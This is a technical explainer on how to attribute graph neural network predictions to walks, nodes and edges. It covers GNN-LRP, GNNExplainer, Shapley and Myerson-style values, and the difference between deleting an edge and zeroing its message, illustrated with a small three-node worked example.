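Capital letters stand for the nodes along the walk and small letters for the neurons inside them. The rule passes relevance from the neurons k of node K down to neuron j of node J, in proportion to what j contributed to each k. The activation of j is hⱼ, and the sum in the denominator runs over all neurons of all nodes that sent messages to K. Ordinary LRP adds up all the relevance a neuron receives from the layer above before passing it on, while GNN-LRP keeps the relevance that arrived through different nodes separate, so each walk gets its own score.

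The modified weight ŵ equals w + γ·max(0, w), which strengthens positive weights and leaves negative ones unchanged. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9. With γ = 0, it passes back 10 and −9, two large scores that nearly cancel. With γ = 1, the positive contribution doubles, and the neuron passes back about 1.8 and −0.8. On the three-node line, all the weights are positive, so every γ gives the same walk scores.

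The theorem covers only the version with γ = 0, which is GNN-GI. For larger γ, a walk's score has no closed formula, and Schnake and colleagues justify the procedure with an approximation that treats part of the relevance as constant near the input. They also kept the biases of their synthetic-data networks at or below zero during training, so that no part of the output came from positive biases, which the walks could not account for.

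### The 2020 experiments

Schnake and colleagues tested the scores with node-flipping, their adaptation of the deletion test for pixels. In the activation task, they start from an empty graph and repeatedly add the node that should raise the output most, according to the explanation. They average the output over these steps, so higher is better. In the pruning task, they remove the nodes that should matter least and average the change in output, so lower is better.

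One dataset consisted of random 20-node graphs from two classes. In the first class, new nodes tended to attach to well-connected nodes, which produced hubs. In the second, they tended to attach to poorly connected ones. Every node had the feature 1, so all the information was in the edges. GNN-LRP showed that a GIN recognised the first class mainly through walks that crossed or stayed at a hub.

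The comparison included GNNExplainer, a method from 2019 that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge so that the weighted graph preserves the prediction. These are some of the activation results:

| Network and data | Nodes, gradient × input | Nodes, LRP | Walks, GNN-GI | Walks, GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, synthetic graphs | 2.00 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.72 | 2.65 |
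| GIN, synthetic graphs | 2.96 | 3.60 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.81 |
| GCN, sentiment of sentences | 19.34 | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.05 | 20.23 |
| VGG-16, images | 9.46 | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 | – |

GNN-LRP had the best result on every pruning task and on all but one activation task. The exception was the sentiment data, where GNNExplainer activated the network slightly faster. GNN-LRP's lead in pruning on that data was also small (20.12 against 20.37). The tables have no error bars, so differences this small may not mean much.

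GNN-LRP differs from the simplest method in both its unit of explanation and its propagation rule, and the table can be used to roughly separate their effects. For the GIN, replacing gradient × input with LRP adds 0.64 when the units are nodes and 0.69 when they are walks, while moving from nodes to walks adds only about 0.3 under either rule. On the synthetic GCN, gradient × input did worse with walks than with nodes. In contrast, most of the gain on the sentences came from using walks, which makes sense for a task where "not" can reverse the meaning of the next word. The more robust rule therefore accounts for much of GNN-LRP's lead, and it would also improve an ordinary node heatmap.

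The test also suits walk scores because, to choose the next node, it estimates the output on a partial graph by adding up the scores inside it, and walk scores can represent effects that two nodes have only together. But the test adds one node at a time, so it may miss parts of the graph that work only jointly, which could understate the advantage of walk scores. The comparison dates from 2020, so it excludes the many later explainers.

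The walks also revealed model behavior that an accuracy figure would miss. The sentiment network treated the name "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative. It misclassified a sarcastic sentence as positive because the relevant walks were too short to connect the words that made it sarcastic. In a network that predicts the energy of molecules from distances between atoms, the average contribution of a bond rose from single to double to triple bonds, although the network had received no bond types. These examples match what a reader or chemist would expect, but they do not measure how faithful the scores are.

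### An image network as a graph

VGG-16, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, can be treated as a GNN whose nodes are image positions on a fixed lattice. Schnake and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to it, but recorded only where each walk entered and left a block of layers because there would be too many full walks to handle.

For a picture of a teapot, the walks in the third block stayed near local edges. Those in the fourth block converged on the handle, the spout and the knob, and those in the fifth converged on the centre of the pot. In a second picture, of an arm holding a dumbbell, blocks three and four processed the two objects separately. Block five joined them near the wrist, which is evidence that the network had learned a combined "dumbbell-arm" concept. A pixel heatmap could mark both objects but could not show that the network had combined them.

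Image heatmaps therefore lose the same kind of information as node heatmaps. But the lattice is the same for every photograph, so the lost information is only about how the network works. On a graph, it is also about the input, because a walk depends on edges that another graph might not have.

### One score per edge per layer

He, Mishne and colleagues analyse a coarser unit that is much cheaper to compute. They give every edge a separate weight in each layer and take the gradient with respect to each weight. In a linear GNN without biases, the output is linear in the weights of any one layer, so the scores within that layer sum to the output. For the line:

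| Layer | Edge a | Edge b | Self-loops | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

This explains why gradient × input gave the two edges a total of 10 earlier. The total summed both layers, which counts the output twice, and left out the 2 units that belong to the self-loops.

Each score in the table also equals the drop in output from removing that edge from that layer alone. Without edge b in the second layer, node 3 keeps only its own value of 1 and the output drops by 5. But a bond or citation exists in every layer or in none, and adding an edge's scores across layers does not always give the effect of deleting it from all of them. If node 3's feature were 3, the scores for b would sum to 12, because the walk 3→2→3 crosses b twice and would be counted twice. Deleting b would lower the output by only 9. The scores of the walks that use b would sum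 to 9, because each walk counts once however often it crosses the edge.

Additivity is no longer guaranteed with ReLU. He, Mishne and colleagues show that it still holds on average if every ReLU is active independently and with the same probability, which is a strong assumption for a trained network. Their experiments support it better, because layer-by-layer gradients and layer-by-layer deletion gave very similar scores on an infection task and several real datasets.

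They also explain what GNNExplainer's edge weights measure. GNNExplainer finds its weights by gradient descent, so if raising an edge's weight always strengthens the prediction, the best weight is 1, and if it always weakens the prediction, the best weight is 0. The size of the effect drops out. On the three-node line both gradients are positive, so GNNExplainer would push both edge weights towards 1 even though edge b matters more. (Its usual penalties on large or intermediate weights can modify this.)

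To check this, they trained a one-layer network to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with a baseline that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest, so edges that counted against the prediction looked the same as irrelevant ones. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class identified the negative evidence. In a four-layer network for the infection task, the similarity to the baseline was still 0.85.

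The proof requires an edge's gradient to keep its sign as the edge's weight moves from 1 to 0. The gradient changed sign for only a small share of edges in the node-classification experiments, but for almost all of them in graph classification. GNNExplainer still often resembled the sign baseline in graph classification, which He, Mishne and colleagues attribute partly to its preference for weights near 0 or 1. The same analysis connects walks with GOAt. Each product in GOAt is a walk through individual neurons, and its score is divided among its factors.

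### Adding up walks without listing them

The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. On a long chain with self-loops, 27 walks reach an interior node in three layers, and 2,187 reach it in seven. The number grows faster when nodes have more neighbours, and the original GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for every walk.

Many questions require only the total score of a set of walks. Schnake and colleagues define the relevance of a subgraph as the total score of all walks that stay inside it. In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) compute this total in a single backward pass. At each layer, they sum the relevance that reaches a node from the subgraph's nodes in the layer above, then pass the sum down once instead of following each walk separately.

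For the subgraph of nodes 2 and 3, the pass starts with 6 at node 3 and sends 5 to node 2 and 1 to node 3. One layer down, node 2's 5 splits into 4 from node 1, which is dropped because node 1 is outside the subgraph, and 1 from node 2 itself. Node 3's 1 comes from node 2. The remaining 1 and 1 add up to 2, which is also the output after deleting node 1.

The cost now grows in proportion to depth. For a five-node subgraph in a standard synthetic benchmark, the times were:

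| Depth of the GIN | Adding up separate walks | Single backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 224 ms | 4.2 ms |
| 5 layers | 6,070 ms | 6.4 ms |
| 7 layers | 142,000 ms | 9.8 ms |

Both procedures compute the same sum, so the saving doesn't change the result. But the sum can be criticized for ignoring every walk that leaves the subgraph. In the line network, this gives node 2 by itself a relevance of 0, even though nothing reaches the output without passing through it. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose counting every walk that touches the subgraph and multiplying its score by a discount α, between 0 and 1, for each position outside the subgraph. Setting α = 0 gives the original definition, while α = 1 gives node 2 the full 6. At α = ½, 1→2→3 contributes 1, 2→2→3 contributes ½ and 2→3→3 contributes ¼, for a total of 1.75.

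The best α depended on the task. Values near 0 worked best when the task was to find a known motif among random edges, while a larger value sometimes helped on molecules and sentences. With the best α for each method, the walk-based scores beat GNNExplainer, a gradient heatmap and CAM in 6 of 8 comparisons. However, the best α was chosen using the test results, and the paper leaves a procedure for setting it in advance to future work.

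### Finding the strongest walks

A sum does not identify the individual routes that someone tracing an infection wants to know. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) search for the highest-scoring walks directly. As in route planning, if the best continuation from each node is known, the search can extend it by one step without listing all the alternatives.

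This works exactly for walks through individual neurons, after extra steps to handle negative factors, but it does not carry over directly to walks through nodes. A node contains many neurons, and a node-level walk's score is the sum of the scores of all the neuron-level walks inside it, so many weak walks can outweigh a single strong one. The best continuation from a node can also depend on which of its neurons the earlier part of the walk used. Their node-level method, AMP-ave, chooses each step by averaging over neurons, so it is approximate. Compared with exhaustive searches on small graphs, it was generally accurate for γ of 0.2 or more but poor for γ = 0.

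One test of walk scoring used simulated epidemics among 1,000 people, where each carrier infected each neighbour with probability 0.6 at every step. A four-layer GCN predicted who would be infected with 82.5% accuracy, close to the 83.1% possible with full knowledge of the process. The five highest-scoring walks included the true infection chain in 94% of cases. Joining the edges with the highest IG scores did clearly worse. IG scores on edges can mark useful connections, but they don't show which of them belong to the same chain.

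Finding the top walk took 0.137 seconds, compared with an estimated 10¹¹ seconds (over 3,000 years) for an exhaustive search. That estimate probably overstates the difficulty, because the paper counts every sequence of five nodes as a walk. A graph of this size has 10¹⁵ such sequences, but in a sparse graph most of them cross missing edges and score zero. Searching only real edges would be much faster, although the time would still grow exponentially with depth.

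He, Mishne and colleagues state that an exact node-level search is possible in similar computing time if the algorithm carries the neuron values along and adds them up only at the end. It is not obvious how this avoids the dependence between earlier and later steps that led Xiong and colleagues to approximate. On the infection task where a network predicts the distance to the nearest infected person, the new search recovered 99.1% of the true paths, compared with 91.1% for AMP-ave, and both took about 8 seconds. The comparison used plain gradients (γ = 0), the setting where AMP-ave is weakest. It also measured agreement with the true infection path, so it does not show that the search always finds the highest-scoring walk.

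### Can people read walk explanations?

Even for a small molecule, a complete walk explanation has too many lines to fit in one picture. Schnake and colleagues used several drawings for paracetamol, one for each number of edges in a walk. The 2023 search shows only the top few walks. Three walks showed all the possible infection chains in one example, and ten walks identified the group of atoms known to make a molecule mutagenic. But a short list of positive walks omits the evidence against the prediction that the full set would include.

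Pooling the walks is another way to shorten the explanation. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) adds up the scores of all walks that visit exactly the same set of nodes. On the line, the set {1, 2, 3} gets 4 and the set {2, 3} gets 2, so two thirds of the output depends on all three nodes together. The number of sets also grows exponentially, and the paper acknowledges that the raw values are hard to interpret, so it lets users ask logical questions, such as how much of a prediction depends on two words together. For the sentence "That was not bad", ordinary LRP gives high scores to "not" and "bad". The pooled scores show that the pair matters and that either word contributes little without the other.

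*Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar grouping to networks that predict the energy of a liquid and represent each molecule as a single bead. It pools GNN-LRP's walks into contributions from pairs and triples of beads, the terms physicists already use to describe such forces. Triples contributed almost nothing in methane but a good deal in water, where hydrogen bonds give the molecules a preferred arrangement. Two different architectures gave similar results. A separate methane model that used only forces between pairs also reproduced the liquid's structure, which supports the methane result independently of the attribution method.

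These contributions would have been harder to separate by perturbing the input. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on models of this kind, points out that moving one atom changes its distance to several others, so the resulting change in energy cannot be attributed to any one pair. Walk scores avoid this problem because they come from the network's computation on the original molecule.

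There is less evidence from ordinary readers. *GraphXAIN* (2024) asked 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to compare GNNExplainer's subgraphs with written narratives, and *GnnXemplar* (2025) asked participants to compare subgraphs with written rules. Neither study included walks, so neither tested whether people understand walk explanations better than node heatmaps. *GnnXemplar* also points out that a picture of a subgraph cannot display a node's features when the node has 128 of them. A drawing of walks has the same limitation, because it shows the route information took to the output but not which of the starting node's features supplied it.

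## Shapley values with nodes as players

Computing walk scores requires the network's weights and activations, while computing the Shapley value requires only the network's outputs with different sets of nodes present. The Shapley value gives one score per node, but on the three-node line 1–2–3 it can credit node 2 for passing on node 1's message, which gradient × input could not. Whether node 2 gets this credit depends on what happens to absent nodes.

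### Choosing the players and the meaning of absence

On a graph, the players in the Shapley value's cooperative game can be nodes or edges (*Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*, 2025). A coalition S is a subset of the players, and v(S) is again the network's output when only the members of S are present. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) describe both the baseline and the choice between replacing features and removing nodes as modelling decisions that define the game.

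The players are nodes 1 and 2 of the line. Node 3 is always present because the output is its final value. The features are again 4, 1 and 0. To make a player absent, we could set its feature to zero or to the average over the graph, 5/3, or we could delete the node and its edges.

| Players present | Feature set to zero | Feature set to the average | Node deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 0 |
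| Node 1 | 4 | 7.33 | 0 |
| Node 2 | 2 | 3.67 | 2 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley value of node 1** | **4** | **2.33** | **2** |
| **Shapley value of node 2** | **2** | **−1.33** | **4** |

With deletion, node 1 adds nothing if it joins first, because its message cannot reach node 3 without node 2. Node 2 then adds 6. If node 2 joins first, it adds 2 and node 1 adds 4. Averaging the two orders gives 2 for node 1 and 4 for node 2. Zeroing the features instead gives 4 and 2. Both pairs sum to 6, but they rank the nodes in opposite order.

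The difference comes from the interaction between the nodes, which is the value they produce together minus what each produces alone:

v(both) − v(node 1) − v(node 2) + v(none) = 6 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 4

This 4 is the score of the walk 1→2→3, which needs both nodes, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. When absence means zeroing a node's feature, the interaction is 0, because the "absent" node 2 still relays messages.

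The average baseline gives a third set of scores, which sum to only 1 because the network already outputs 5 when both nodes have average features. Node 2 gets a negative score because its feature is below average, even though deleting it would reduce the output to 0.

### GraphSVX: isolating nodes and reconnecting them

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) explains a node's classification by treating the other nodes in the graph and the node's own features as players. The method replaces an absent feature with its average value over the dataset and removes an absent node's edges.

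Isolating the nodes outside a coalition underestimates the contribution of distant nodes. If a node three steps from the classified node is alone in a coalition, it has no connection to the classified node and appears to contribute nothing. GraphSVX therefore restores one shortest path between the two and gives the nodes along it average features.

On the three-node line, this repair largely undoes the deletion, because it restores node 2 to relay node 1's message when node 1 is alone. If the average feature is 0, the coalition values become 0, 4, 2 and 6, and the Shapley values are 4 and 2, as with zeroed features. If the average is 1, node 1 gets 5 and node 2 gets 1, since node 1 brings in node 2's average feature whenever it joins first and gets the credit for it. The repair captures node 1's indirect influence but hides node 2's role as a relay.

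Duval and Malliaros derive their scores from the conditional expectation by assuming that the features are independent, as KernelSHAP does, and that the model is linear, which lets them replace the average output with the output at the average features. A trained GNN is usually not linear. To limit the number of coalitions, they leave out nodes too far away to affect the output, and they sample feature coalitions and node coalitions separately. The node scores then sum to the difference between the model's output and its output when the classified node is isolated.

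On benchmarks with known motifs, GraphSVX was more accurate than three other explainers on all but one task. Duval and Malliaros also added noisy features and nodes to the citation networks Cora and PubMed and retrained the GNNs. GraphSVX almost never selected the noise, though GNNExplainer did nearly as well at avoiding the noisy nodes. This shows that GraphSVX filters out irrelevant inputs, but a method could do that and still rank a source and a relay in the wrong order.

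*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) avoids disconnection in another way. It studies graphs whose edges are events, each with a time and a set of features. The events are the players, and an absent event stays in the graph as an "average event" with typical features and timing. The method then divides each event's score among its features, its timing and the features of the node it came from, using the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value in which the members of a group always join one after another. The Owen value guarantees that the parts' scores sum to the event's own score, which ordinary Shapley values for all the parts would not. These scores for the parts revealed that a common implementation of a temporal attention network extracted timestamps incorrectly.

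### Exact values from a limited receptive field

A graph with n nodes has 2ⁿ coalitions, over a billion for a molecule of 30 atoms. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, show that a GNN's architecture can make most of them unnecessary. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, first breaks the game into Möbius interactions. The Möbius interaction of a set S is the part of the output that all the members of S produce together and that no smaller group produces:

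m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

In the deletion game on the line, the interaction m is 0 for node 1 alone, 2 for node 2 alone and 4 for the pair. A coalition's value is the sum of the interactions of all its subsets. Dividing each interaction equally among its members gives the Shapley values, which here are 4/2 = 2 for node 1 and 2 + 4/2 = 4 for node 2.

The saving is possible because most interactions in a GNN are zero. After ℓ layers, a node's final representation depends only on the nodes within ℓ steps, its receptive field. Changing the features of a node outside that field doesn't affect the representation, so any set that includes an outside node has zero interaction for that representation. If the readout adds or averages the final representations and applies a linear output layer, the prediction is a weighted sum of those representations, and each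 of its interactions is the same weighted sum of their interactions. A set can then have a nonzero interaction only if all its members are in a single receptive field.

For a one-layer GNN on a chain of 30 nodes, each receptive field has at most three consecutive nodes. Only 116 sets of nodes, including the empty one, fit inside such a field, so 116 runs of the network replace about 1.07 billion. A two-layer GNN needs 432 runs. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain, but exponentially with the size of the receptive field. On the three-node line, two layers already cover the whole graph, so the method saves no runs.

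The result depends on the readout and on the definition of absence. Fumagalli and colleagues explain the class scores before the softmax, because the softmax would mix the contributions of distant nodes. They set an absent node's features to the graph's average and keep the edges. The result also holds for other kinds of masking that don't change the representation of any node whose receptive field excludes the masked node, but deletion can break that condition. In a GCN, deleting a node changes its neighbours' degrees, which changes the weights of their messages and extends the node's influence one step further. If the readout averages over the remaining nodes, deleting any node changes the divisor for all the others.

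The experiments used GCNs, GINs and GATs trained on eight chemical datasets. For one 30-atom molecule, the exact calculation took 7,693 runs. Across the mutagenicity dataset, the number of runs fell by a factor of about 10⁵ for one-layer networks, 10⁴ for two layers and 10² for three. Many graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 10⁵ runs with one or two layers, but densely connected graphs still required a lot of computation.

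The interactions also matched some chemical knowledge. In a molecule that the network correctly classified as mutagenic, the bonds within the NO₂ groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms by themselves. In a molecule containing benzene, the largest positive interaction was among all six carbon atoms in the ring.

When Fumagalli and colleagues replaced the linear readout with a small neural network, accuracy was similar, but interactions appeared between atoms that shared no receptive field. They point out that many Shapley-based explainers for GNNs implicitly treat such interactions as negligible. That assumption is worth checking when the readout is non-linear.

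For networks or graphs where the exact method is too slow, Heidari and Rabusseau train a compact model of the game. It has one small table of numbers per node, and information passes between tables only along the graph's edges. They compute Shapley values from this model with an integral over t from 0 to 1, where t is the probability that each node is present. For the deletion game on the line, the expected output is 2z₂ + 4z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the probabilities that nodes 1 and 2 are present. IG on the two edges also gave 2 and 4 because it integrated the same polynomial.

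On molecular benchmarks, the cosine similarity to the exact Shapley values exceeded 0.99 with as few as 50 runs of the original network. Long-range interactions that do not follow the graph can require larger tables. Neither method determines whether the game is the right one. For example, GraphSHAP-IQ with a zero baseline would return exactly 4 and 2 on the line and give the relay no credit.

### Games that respect connectivity

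The ordinary Shapley value averages over all coalitions, including those whose members have no path between them. An early attempt to account for connections, *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018), limits the calculation to coalitions near the scored feature, or to connected ones, and also applies to image grids. It treats both as approximations to the ordinary Shapley value under assumptions about the data, whereas later work on GNNs computes a different value.

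#### The Myerson value

The Myerson value, from a 1977 paper in game theory, is the Shapley value of a modified game in which the value of a disconnected coalition is the sum of the values of its connected pieces. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to avoid running the network on disconnected graphs, which may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

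A message-passing network already processes disconnected pieces separately, so whether the change matters depends on how the readout combines them. If the readout sums the nodes' outputs through a linear layer with no constant term, the modified game is identical to the deletion game, and on the line the Myerson value also gives 2 and 4. The games differ if the readout averages. With node 2 deleted, nodes 1 and 3 end with the values 4 and 0, which average to 2, while node 1 alone gives 4. Adding node 3 therefore lowers the output by 2, even though it exchanges no messages with node 1. The Myerson game assigns the pair 4 + 0 = 4, so node 3 contributes 0 to it.

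Bui and colleagues extend the Myerson value to interactions between nodes. Their version keeps the axiom of linearity, under which the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores, and changes three other Shapley axioms:

- The null-player axiom gives zero to a player that never changes the output. Here the test covers only connected coalitions, so a node gets no credit for interacting with nodes it cannot reach.
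- Symmetry gives equal scores to players with equal contributions. Its replacement says that if the value of one connected coalition changes, the scores of all its members change equally. Two nodes can therefore differ because of their positions in the graph.
- Efficiency, or completeness, now applies to each connected component separately, since one component should not receive credit for another's output. For a connected graph this is the ordinary requirement.

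Myerson's original fairness condition requires that removing an edge change the scores of the nodes at its two ends by the same amount. Removing edge a from the line reduces node 1's score from 2 to 0 and node 2's from 4 to 2. The condition is less natural when the edge joins a hub to a node with no other connections, because removing the edge isolates that node but may hardly affect the hub.

MAGE, an explainer built by Bui and colleagues, computes an interaction for every pair of nodes and then searches for several connected groups with strong interactions. Replacing Shapley interactions with Myerson ones raised the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the known motif, from 0.709 to 0.858 on BA-2Motifs and from 0.636 to 0.832 on a second synthetic dataset. The gains are good evidence that the restriction helped to find the motifs in these networks. They also suggest that the networks' outputs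 were not simply sums over components, since the two games would otherwise have been the same.

MAGE needs to evaluate only connected subgraphs. On one set of sentences it used about 2,000 runs per explanation, compared with 17,000 for GStarX and 255,000 for SubgraphX, which searches for a connected subgraph with a high Shapley value. But the Myerson game lets all the nodes in a connected component interact, no matter how far apart they are, while a GNN with few layers does not. Bui and colleagues leave this mismatch as an open problem. Adding the values of separate pieces can also produce an impossible total. If v is a probability and two pieces each give 0.9, the modified game assigns them 1.8 together.

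#### GStarX

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, take a different value from game theory, due to Hamiache and Navarro. It starts from the surplus that a connected coalition S creates with a neighbouring node j:

surplus = v(S with j) − v(S) − v(j)

For every neighbour j, each step adds a small fraction of this surplus to the value of S. If a coalition is disconnected, the step handles each connected piece separately. The values converge as this step is repeated, and a node's score is the final value of the coalition containing only that node. Zhang and colleagues compare the procedure to message passing because credit, like messages, moves between neighbours one step at a time.

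The effect appears on the line if node 3 is also a player and the output counts as 0 when node 3 is absent. Nodes 2 and 3 together produce 2, and all three together produce a further 4. The Shapley value splits each amount equally among the nodes involved. The Hamiache–Navarro value also splits the 2 equally, but it gives half of the 4 to node 2 and a quarter to each end node.

| Value | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Sum |
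|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley or Myerson | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 6 |
| Hamiache–Navarro | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The scores still sum to the output, so efficiency holds, but symmetry does not. All three nodes are equally necessary for the output of 4, yet node 2 gets half, more than either of the others, because it connects them. Giving a connecting node more credit is reasonable, but nothing in the network's output implies that its share should be exactly half.

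Zhang and colleagues motivate GStarX with a sentence that contains "good-natured" and "not a bad way to spend an hour". The Shapley value includes the coalition of "not" and "good", which lowers the score of "good", even though no edge joins the two words in the sentence's graph. GStarX lets them interact only when the coalition also contains "bad", which links them. It gave "good" a normalised score of 0.115, compared with 0.037 from GraphSVX. But the network used max pooling over its nodes, so two words can affect each other's contributions without exchanging messages. If the network combines "not" with "good" in its readout, a score that excludes this combination matches the sentence's grammar better than the network's computation.

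GStarX had the highest average score across six datasets, 0.573 against 0.557 for SubgraphX, and came first on four of them. The score combines the effects of removing the selected nodes and of keeping only those nodes. In one mutagenic molecule, GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms of the NO₂ groups, and the network's prediction was more confident on those atoms alone than on the whole molecule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network needs only the oxygen for its prediction. The network's output may instead be unreliable on a few disconnected atoms, because its training data could not have included such a molecule.

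Another way to respect connectivity is to restrict the order in which players join. *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation* (2025), which values nodes by their usefulness to a trained GNN's performance, averages only over orders that satisfy constraints from the graph. If node 1 on the line may join only after node 2 has connected it to node 3, only one order remains. The relay, node 2, then gets 2, and the source, node 1, gets 4. The Shapley values for the same deletion game are the reverse, although they also account for the connections.

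### Redundant neighbours

In many graphs, connected nodes tend to be alike, a property called homophily. A paper on genetics, for example, mostly cites other papers on genetics. Its neighbours may then carry the same information, and the network may need only one of them.

Suppose a node has two neighbours that both indicate "genetics", and the output is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Each neighbour adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. With ten such neighbours, each gets 0.1. Deleting all ten would reduce the output to 0, but deleting any one changes nothing, so a test that removes single nodes would give each of them a score of zero.

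Statisticians have described the same dilution in regression. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) considers d perfectly correlated variables, only one of which appears in the true equation, with coefficient β. That variable's Shapley value is β²/d, which approaches zero as d grows. *MinShap* (2026) shows the opposite error, in which a variable gets a positive Shapley value even though it adds no information once the others are known. Both results concern a variable's importance across a whole dataset, but they come from the same averaging over coalitions.

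*Zorro* (2021) found direct evidence of redundancy in GNNs. Its repeated search extracted several explanations of a single prediction that had no elements in common, and each was enough to lead the network to the same decision. Redundancy also complicates testing because comparing an explanation with only one of several correct answers can make a good method look bad, as *GNNInterpreter* (2022) explains.

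Interactions can reveal redundancy. In the example with two neighbours, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and a negative value means that the nodes can replace each other. But interactions also weaken as the number of redundant neighbours grows. With ten neighbours, the standard Shapley interaction for each pair is only −1/9. Treating all ten as one player gives the group its full score of 1, but this requires knowing which nodes belong together. If the group includes only nine of them, the group and the tenth neighbour each get ½.

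This dilution depends on the network. If the output were the sum of the neighbours' features, zeroing would leave each neighbour with its full contribution, however similar the neighbours were. Conditional filling-in would still divide the credit between similar neighbours, as it did with the copied feature.

Conditional filling would also be hard to carry out on a graph. For tabular data, *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) finds the training examples that most resemble the input in the columns that are present and copies the missing values from them. This works because every example has the same columns. An atom in one molecule has no fixed counterpart in another, and a citation network may be the only graph of its kind. Conditional filling would need a model of a node's features given the other nodes and the edges, since under homophily an edge is evidence about the features of the nodes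 it connects. The model would have to fill in all the absent nodes jointly, because drawing each one separately, an option described in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), would create neighbours that resemble each other less than real ones do. If absence means deletion, the model would also have to generate plausible nodes and edges.

Even a perfect model of this kind could make an important neighbour look minor. Suppose every feature is 1 or −1, each equally common, and each neighbour independently matches the classified node with probability 0.9. The network outputs only neighbour u's feature, and in the case being explained every feature is 1. Independent filling gives u a score of 1. Under conditioning, the classified node's own feature already predicts u's, so the expected output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 before any neighbour joins, and u gets a score of only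 0.2.

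## What it means to remove a node or an edge

Deletion tests, occlusion and Shapley values all compare a network's output on the full input with its output when part of the input is missing. In an image, the researcher has to fill the missing pixels with some colour, but the grid and the convolution weights stay the same.

Removing an edge in a GCN or GAT also changes the weights on the remaining messages, so the researcher has to decide whether to count that change as part of the removal.

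### Deleting an edge or silencing it

Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish two operations that researchers call deletion. Structural deletion removes the edge and recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, such as degrees and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero, leaving the weights of all other messages unchanged.

Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, so each message has weight 1/3, and two of the three edges are then removed. Structural deletion leaves the node with one neighbour, whose message gets weight 1. Message suppression keeps all three neighbours but sets two of their messages to zero, so the remaining message keeps its weight of 1/3. If every message is 6, the node's value is 6 before the removal, 6 after structural deletion and 2 after suppression. Both methods describe the network correctly,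 even though the two edges make no difference under structural deletion and supply two thirds of the node's value under suppression.

Nodes offer a further option, since a researcher can also zero a node's features and let it go on relaying messages.

On the three-node line 1–2–3, the two ways of removing an edge have given the same result so far because the messages have fixed weights. They can give different results when the line uses a GCN's degree normalisation. In this example, nodes 1, 2 and 3 have features 4, 1 and 3, and the output is node 3's value after two layers.

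| Edges removed | Output, message suppression | Output, structural deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.257 | 2.257 |
| a (between nodes 1 and 2) | 1.590 | 2.000 |
| b (between nodes 2 and 3) | 0.750 | 3.000 |
| Both | 0.750 | 3.000 |

Suppressing edge b lowers the output, but structurally deleting it raises the output. With edge b in the graph, node 3's self-loop has weight ½, so after two layers its own feature contributes 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75. Suppression keeps that weight. Structural deletion leaves node 3 with no neighbours, so its self-loop gets weight 1 and its whole feature of 3 reaches the output.

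### When the two operations agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression give identical outputs if the readout uses only the final node values and every layer meets two conditions. Adding a zero message must not change the combined message, and the weights on the surviving messages must not depend on which other edges exist. The proof is by induction over the layers, since both operations start from the same features and, under these conditions, node values that agree before a layer also agree after it.

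GIN with sum aggregation meets both conditions, since zeros do not change a sum and every message has weight 1. A GCN fails the second because removing an edge changes the degrees. GATv2, a later version of GAT, also fails the second because its softmax divides by a total over the neighbourhood, and removing a neighbour shrinks that total. Averaging fails the first condition because the zeros still count in the denominator.

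For networks that add up weighted messages, the difference in the first layer has a simple form. At each node it equals

Σ (new weight − old weight) · message, summed over the surviving edges

The removed edges contribute nothing to this sum because their messages are absent in one case and zero in the other, so the entire difference comes from the edges that were kept. Larger weight changes don't necessarily make this difference larger, since positive and negative messages can cancel.

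When every possible set of edges was removed in turn from a small irregular graph, the largest gap in the output of untrained networks was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for the GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. GraphSAGE, which can either add or average its messages, had a largest gap of 0 when it added and 0.410 when it averaged, with the same weights. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If a node averages its messages after multiplying each by the number of neighbours, the two violations cancel and the result is an ordinary sum.

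### Two complete sets of edge scores

An explainer can have the ambiguity between deleting an edge and zeroing its message built into it before anyone tests its scores. Edge integrated gradients (IG) scales each edge by a fractional weight that rises from zero to one. If the weights are applied before normalisation, the path starts from a graph with no edges. If they are applied to the messages after normalisation, the edges are still there at the start of the path but carry only zeros. In both cases, the scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the full graph and its output on the baseline used.

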